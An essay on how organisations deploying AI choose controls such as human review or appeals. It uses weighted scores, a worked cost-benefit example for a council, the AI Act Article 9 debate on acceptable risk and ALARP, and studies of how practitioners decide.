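| | Protection | Low cost | Speed | Total, weights 50/25/25 | Total, weights 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.50 | 3.20 |
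| Appeals | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.25 | 3.50 |

Lowering the weight on protection from 50% to 40% reverses the ranking, and hardly anyone could explain why 50% is the better choice. Low cost can also make up for weak protection, and the points in Canada's questionnaire have the same flaw. One remedy is to set a minimum level of protection and score only the options that meet it.

The marks are as uncertain as the weights. With the first set of weights, giving human review a 4 for protection would lower its total to 3.0 and put appeals ahead. Assessors often differ by one mark. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 instances. Their scores matched in 60% of instances and were within one level in 96.7%. They disagreed most where the documentation described a control but no separate evidence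 showed it in operation. The study gave ambiguous cases the lower score, a cautious rule that deployers could copy.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) found a similar result when four people independently classified 87 requirements in the AI Act. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for requirements about documents and 0.61 for those about risks specific to AI. People seem to agree more readily on whether a document is required than on what might go wrong.

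Asking several people helps, as long as they don't just copy the most senior one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates over several rounds. Its 272 experts estimated how likely each level of severity was, instead of choosing a single score. A deployer could run a small version with five people, including someone from the affected population. They would write down their estimates privately, discuss where they differed most, and estimate again.

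### A pilot, when somebody can find out the answer

Some disagreements about controls are about facts. If one manager thinks reviewers will catch most errors and another thinks they will get bored, a trial can settle the matter faster than a meeting. The European Commission's *Article 9* page says that under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must test against measures and thresholds set beforehand, and may test in real-world conditions. Amsterdam's pilot had no threshold set beforehand.

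A pilot gives misleading results if its conditions are better than those of ordinary use. Reviewers may be fresh, keen and aware of being watched, and the hardest cases may go to specialists. A short pilot will also miss rare harms, and no pilot can determine how much unfairness a city's residents should tolerate. If an error can't be undone, the pilot may cause the harm it is supposed to measure. A silent trial, like the one in London's breast screening services, avoids that risk.

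### Human review or appeals: a worked example

Suppose a council uses an AI system to make 10,000 decisions a year, 300 of them wrongful refusals. It can pay £40,000 for people to review every decision before it goes out, which would catch 60% of the errors. Or it can rely on appeals, which cost the council £50 each. Of the people wrongly refused, 30% would appeal, and 90% of their appeals would succeed.

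errors corrected by review = 300 × 60% = 180

appeals = 300 × 30% = 90, costing 90 × £50 = £4,500

errors corrected by appeals = 90 × 90% = 81

At first the decisions are about parking permits, and a wrongful refusal costs the applicant about £100 in parking fees, which the council can refund.

net benefit of review = 180 × £100 − £40,000 = −£22,000

net benefit of appeals = 81 × £100 − £4,500 = £3,600

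Appeals are clearly better here. The table shows what happens when the council uses the same system for other decisions, or when people behave differently.

| Decision | Harm per error | Errors reviewers catch | Harmed people who appeal | Net benefit of review | Net benefit of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | £100, can be undone | 60% | 30% | −£22,000 | £3,600 |
| Emergency rent help | £2,000, can't be undone | 60% | 30% | £320,000 | −£4,500 |
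| Grants, alert reviewers | £2,000, can be undone | 60% | 30% | £320,000 | £157,500 |
| Grants, tired reviewers | £2,000, can be undone | 10% | 30% | £20,000 | £157,500 |
| Grants, tired reviewers and few appeals | £2,000, can be undone | 10% | 5% | £20,000 | £26,250 |

A family refused emergency rent help has lost its home by the time anyone hears its appeal, so appeals correct nothing, and the council still pays £4,500 to hear them. The council can pay a grant late, so appeals are worth having for grants, but alert reviewers prevent more than twice as many errors as appeals correct. If the reviewers are tired, they catch only 30 errors, and appeals are clearly the better control.

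In the last row, only 5% of those harmed appeal, so appeals correct 13.5 errors on average and leave 286.5 people harmed, compared with 270 under tired reviewers. Appeals are still £6,250 better overall because they cost the council only £750. More data wouldn't settle which to choose, because someone who cares only about the total would choose appeals, while someone who thinks the council owes each applicant a correct decision would choose review.

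The council can use the same arithmetic to decide which facts are worth finding out. If the harm can be undone and the original rates hold, review is better than appeals once an error costs more than about £359. For the grants, review is better if reviewers catch more than about 33% of errors. The council only needs to know which side of 33% its reviewers are on, and it could find out by planting 20 known errors among the cases. If seven or more catches count as a pass, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would fail less than 1% of the time, and reviewers who catch 10% would pass less than 1% of the time.

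A council can also use both controls. With alert reviewers, about 36 of the 120 people affected by errors the reviewers missed would appeal, and the combined net benefit would be £383,000, more than either control achieves alone. With tired reviewers, adding a £40,000 review to appeals would gain just £4,250.

The example leaves out some drawbacks of appeals. People who were correctly refused may also appeal, and another 100 such appeals would turn the £3,600 gain on parking permits into a £1,400 loss. Appealing also takes applicants' time, and reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions.

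### As far as possible, or only as far as reasonable

Reviewing the parking permits would prevent 180 errors, but it would cost more than those errors do. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act ever requires a company to reduce risk when doing so costs more than it saves. The dispute is mainly about Article 9, which covers providers of high-risk systems.

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have made providers reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) compared this with the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required reduction "as far as technically feasible" and a remaining risk that is "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text includes "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably".

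The case for a strict reading starts with the phrase "technically feasible", which refers to what engineers can do and doesn't mention what the company would like to spend. Legislators could have included "reasonably" in the sentence about acceptable risk, but left it out. The Commission has also read similar words strictly before. For medical devices, it insisted on reducing risks without room for economic considerations. The strongest argument seems to be the moral one. The provider keeps whatever it saves on safety while other people suffer the errors, so if a rule lets it weigh cost against harm, it has an incentive to settle every doubt in its own favour.

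People who prefer a reasonableness standard reply that one more precaution is always possible. The organisations that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic reasoning in a separate document. If companies weigh costs anyway, making them hide that reasoning protects nobody. Reducing a risk can also remove the benefit. For example, a surgical device is very safe if its power is turned down far enough, but it no longer works.

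This side can also cite the final text of the AI Act. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or information, and it asks for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. *Risk Management under the AI Act* (Göhsl, 2025) takes a law and economics perspective, which suggests adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents.

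UK safety law has a standard between the two, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, quotes a common interpretation, under which a company must keep reducing risk until the sacrifice is "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. Reviewing the parking permits would cost £40,000 and prevent £18,000 of harm, a ratio of 2.2. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the review, but ALARP would require it if gross disproportion began at a ratio of three. Some risk managers accept a higher ratio as the danger grows, so a company would have to spend proportionately more to prevent deaths than to prevent parking fees.

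Teichmann reads the final Act this way in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino had suggested ALARP as a compromise. The EU's courts have not settled whether ALARP is strict enough. The Commission once sued the UK over a similar standard for safety at work. Novelli and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not clearly identified the standard that the UK had failed to meet. The Court took no position on whether the British standard was compatible with EU law.

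*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the Act for not letting a provider weigh a system's remaining risk against its benefits. Without that analysis, a tool that speeds up cancer diagnosis and a tool that awards staff bonuses would have to meet the same test of acceptable risk.

Technical standards probably won't settle the disagreement. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft European standard, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify any acceptable levels. Public consultation on the draft in Germany ended on 11 November 2026. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technical standards, notes that there are many methods for deciding how much risk to health and safety is acceptable, but that methods for other risks are lacking. Teichmann also points out that the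 Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or loss of privacy.

The ALARP reading seems better, because "an appropriate balance" would mean very little if cost never counted. But these duties don't apply yet, and no court has interpreted them. The dispute is also narrower than it seems, because "technically feasible" applies to the design of the system. For risks that design can't eliminate, Article 9 requires "adequate" controls "where appropriate", so even on the strict reading a company wouldn't have to add every possible human check. A cautious provider could reduce the risk of grave, irreversible harm as far as engineering allows, and weigh cost against risk only for errors that a refund would fix.

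### How practitioners make the choice

In practice, people often choose without any of these methods. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They found plenty of ethical concern but few working procedures for turning it into decisions.

Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, looked more closely at how people reason. They gave 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents three invented dilemmas, for example about software that schedules factory workers and may disadvantage some groups. They had expected participants to weigh values such as fairness and privacy, but most seldom did. The answers fell into three styles:

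- **Customer-centred.** The tool is neutral, and the customer decides how to use it within the law.
- **Design-centred.** The system needs technical safeguards, and a person should make the final decision.
- **Ethics-centred.** Some things are wrong even if they are legal, and AI should meet a higher standard than people do.

Most participants kept to one style throughout. One product manager, for example, gave ethics-centred answers in eight of the ten parts. If this is typical, the control a team chooses may depend on who attends the meeting. A customer-centred manager would offer the factory a setting and let the factory decide, a design-centred engineer would add a supervisor's sign-off, and an ethics-centred colleague might refuse to build the feature. Eleven interviews about hypothetical cases can't show how common each style is, but a deployer can easily invite people who reason differently.

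Practitioners' priorities may also differ from the public's. Roberts and Zarrin describe a 2022 survey in which the public emphasised safety, privacy and performance more, while practitioners were more likely to prioritise fairness, inclusiveness and dignity. But in *Are We Aligned?* (2025), practitioners and a representative sample of Americans gave very similar answers when they had to choose between two values in a specific situation. Both findings could be right, because people who rank abstract values differently may still agree about a particular case. A deployer that consults the public should therefore describe the actual decision, including who would be hurt, instead of asking how much people care about privacy.

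### What to write down

A decision between defensible options is easy to forget and easy to rewrite later. After an accident, the danger looks obvious to everyone, including people who approved the system. A dated record protects those who made a careful choice, and it exposes those who never compared anything. For the council's grants, it could be as short as this:

| Entry | Grant decisions |
|---|---|
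| Chosen controls | Human review of every decision, plus appeals |
| Rejected option | Appeals alone |
| Reason | Appeals correct 81 errors, both controls together about 212 |
| Remaining risk | About 88 wrongful refusals a year |
| Owner | The head of grants, by name, with authority to pause the system |
| Triggers for review | Reviewers catch fewer than 7 of 20 planted errors; the supplier changes the model; the council uses the system for something urgent |

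The rejected option is probably the most useful entry, and the one people are most likely to leave out. If reviewers tire or wages rise, the next manager can see what the alternative was and whether the reason for rejecting it still holds.

The reason should explain why the council accepts the remaining risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into a list of questions for providers of hiring software. Those that would suit any deployer include how the organisation defines an acceptable risk, why each remaining risk meets that definition, and why eliminating it isn't reasonably feasible. The council could honestly answer the last question with "too expensive" if it also records the figures.

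The owner needs to be one person, because a committee can't notice a problem that arises between meetings. The triggers matter because few people reopen a decision without a reason. The UK government's toolkit suggests reassessing risks when a team updates the model and after each trial release. It also recommends a plan for responding if a risk occurs, which it calls an important option that teams often overlook.

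People can still write a record of their reasons after choosing a control, to justify the choice. Completing and dating the record before launch makes this harder, as does having it checked by someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

### Whether context becomes an excuse for the cheapest control

Critics of context-based choice worry that it gives every deployer an argument for doing less. The council's budget, for example, doesn't include applicants' losses, so the council would compare only the £40,000 cost of review with the £4,500 cost of appeals. It could save another £3,750 by hiding the appeals form so well that only 5% of people find it. It could plausibly defend each decision as proportionate.

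Gasiola and colleagues call a related tactic "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation of risk that suits it. A company that counts only observed harms has a reason to collect little data, since it assigns unrecorded harms a probability of zero. Competition adds to the pressure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino say fear of falling behind OpenAI led Google to announce that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted.

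The usual reply is to set fixed minimums that nobody can waive by appealing to context. Suppose a regulator requires controls to correct at least half of all wrongful decisions wherever an error costs someone £1,000 or more. For the grants, appeals alone would fail because they correct only 27% of errors, and tired reviewers would fail too. The council could still choose between keeping its reviewers alert, improving the model and deciding the harder cases by hand, but it could no longer choose the cheapest option on the grounds that it was proportionate.

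Fixed minimums have problems of their own. The tired reviewers who catch 10% of errors would satisfy a minimum that only requires a person to review each decision. A minimum that requires a result works only if somebody measures the result and somebody else checks the measurement, which rarely happened under New York's hiring law. If the regulator applied the same minimum to parking permits, the council could spend £40,000 to prevent £18,000 of harm. And if the council estimates the harm itself, it may choose a figure low enough to avoid the requirement, such as £990 per error.

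The reply therefore works only if someone other than the deployer sets the minimum and the value of the harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and affected groups to help make these judgements, partly because engineers have no special authority to decide how much unfairness others should accept. Deployers would still be free to choose among controls above the minimum, where their knowledge of the setting is most useful.

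Some minimum controls are cheap enough to apply nearly everywhere. If telling people how to appeal raised the share who do so from 5% to 30%, the council would correct about 67 more errors a year. Even for parking permits, the net benefit would rise from £600 to £3,600, not counting the cost of adding a paragraph to the refusal letter.
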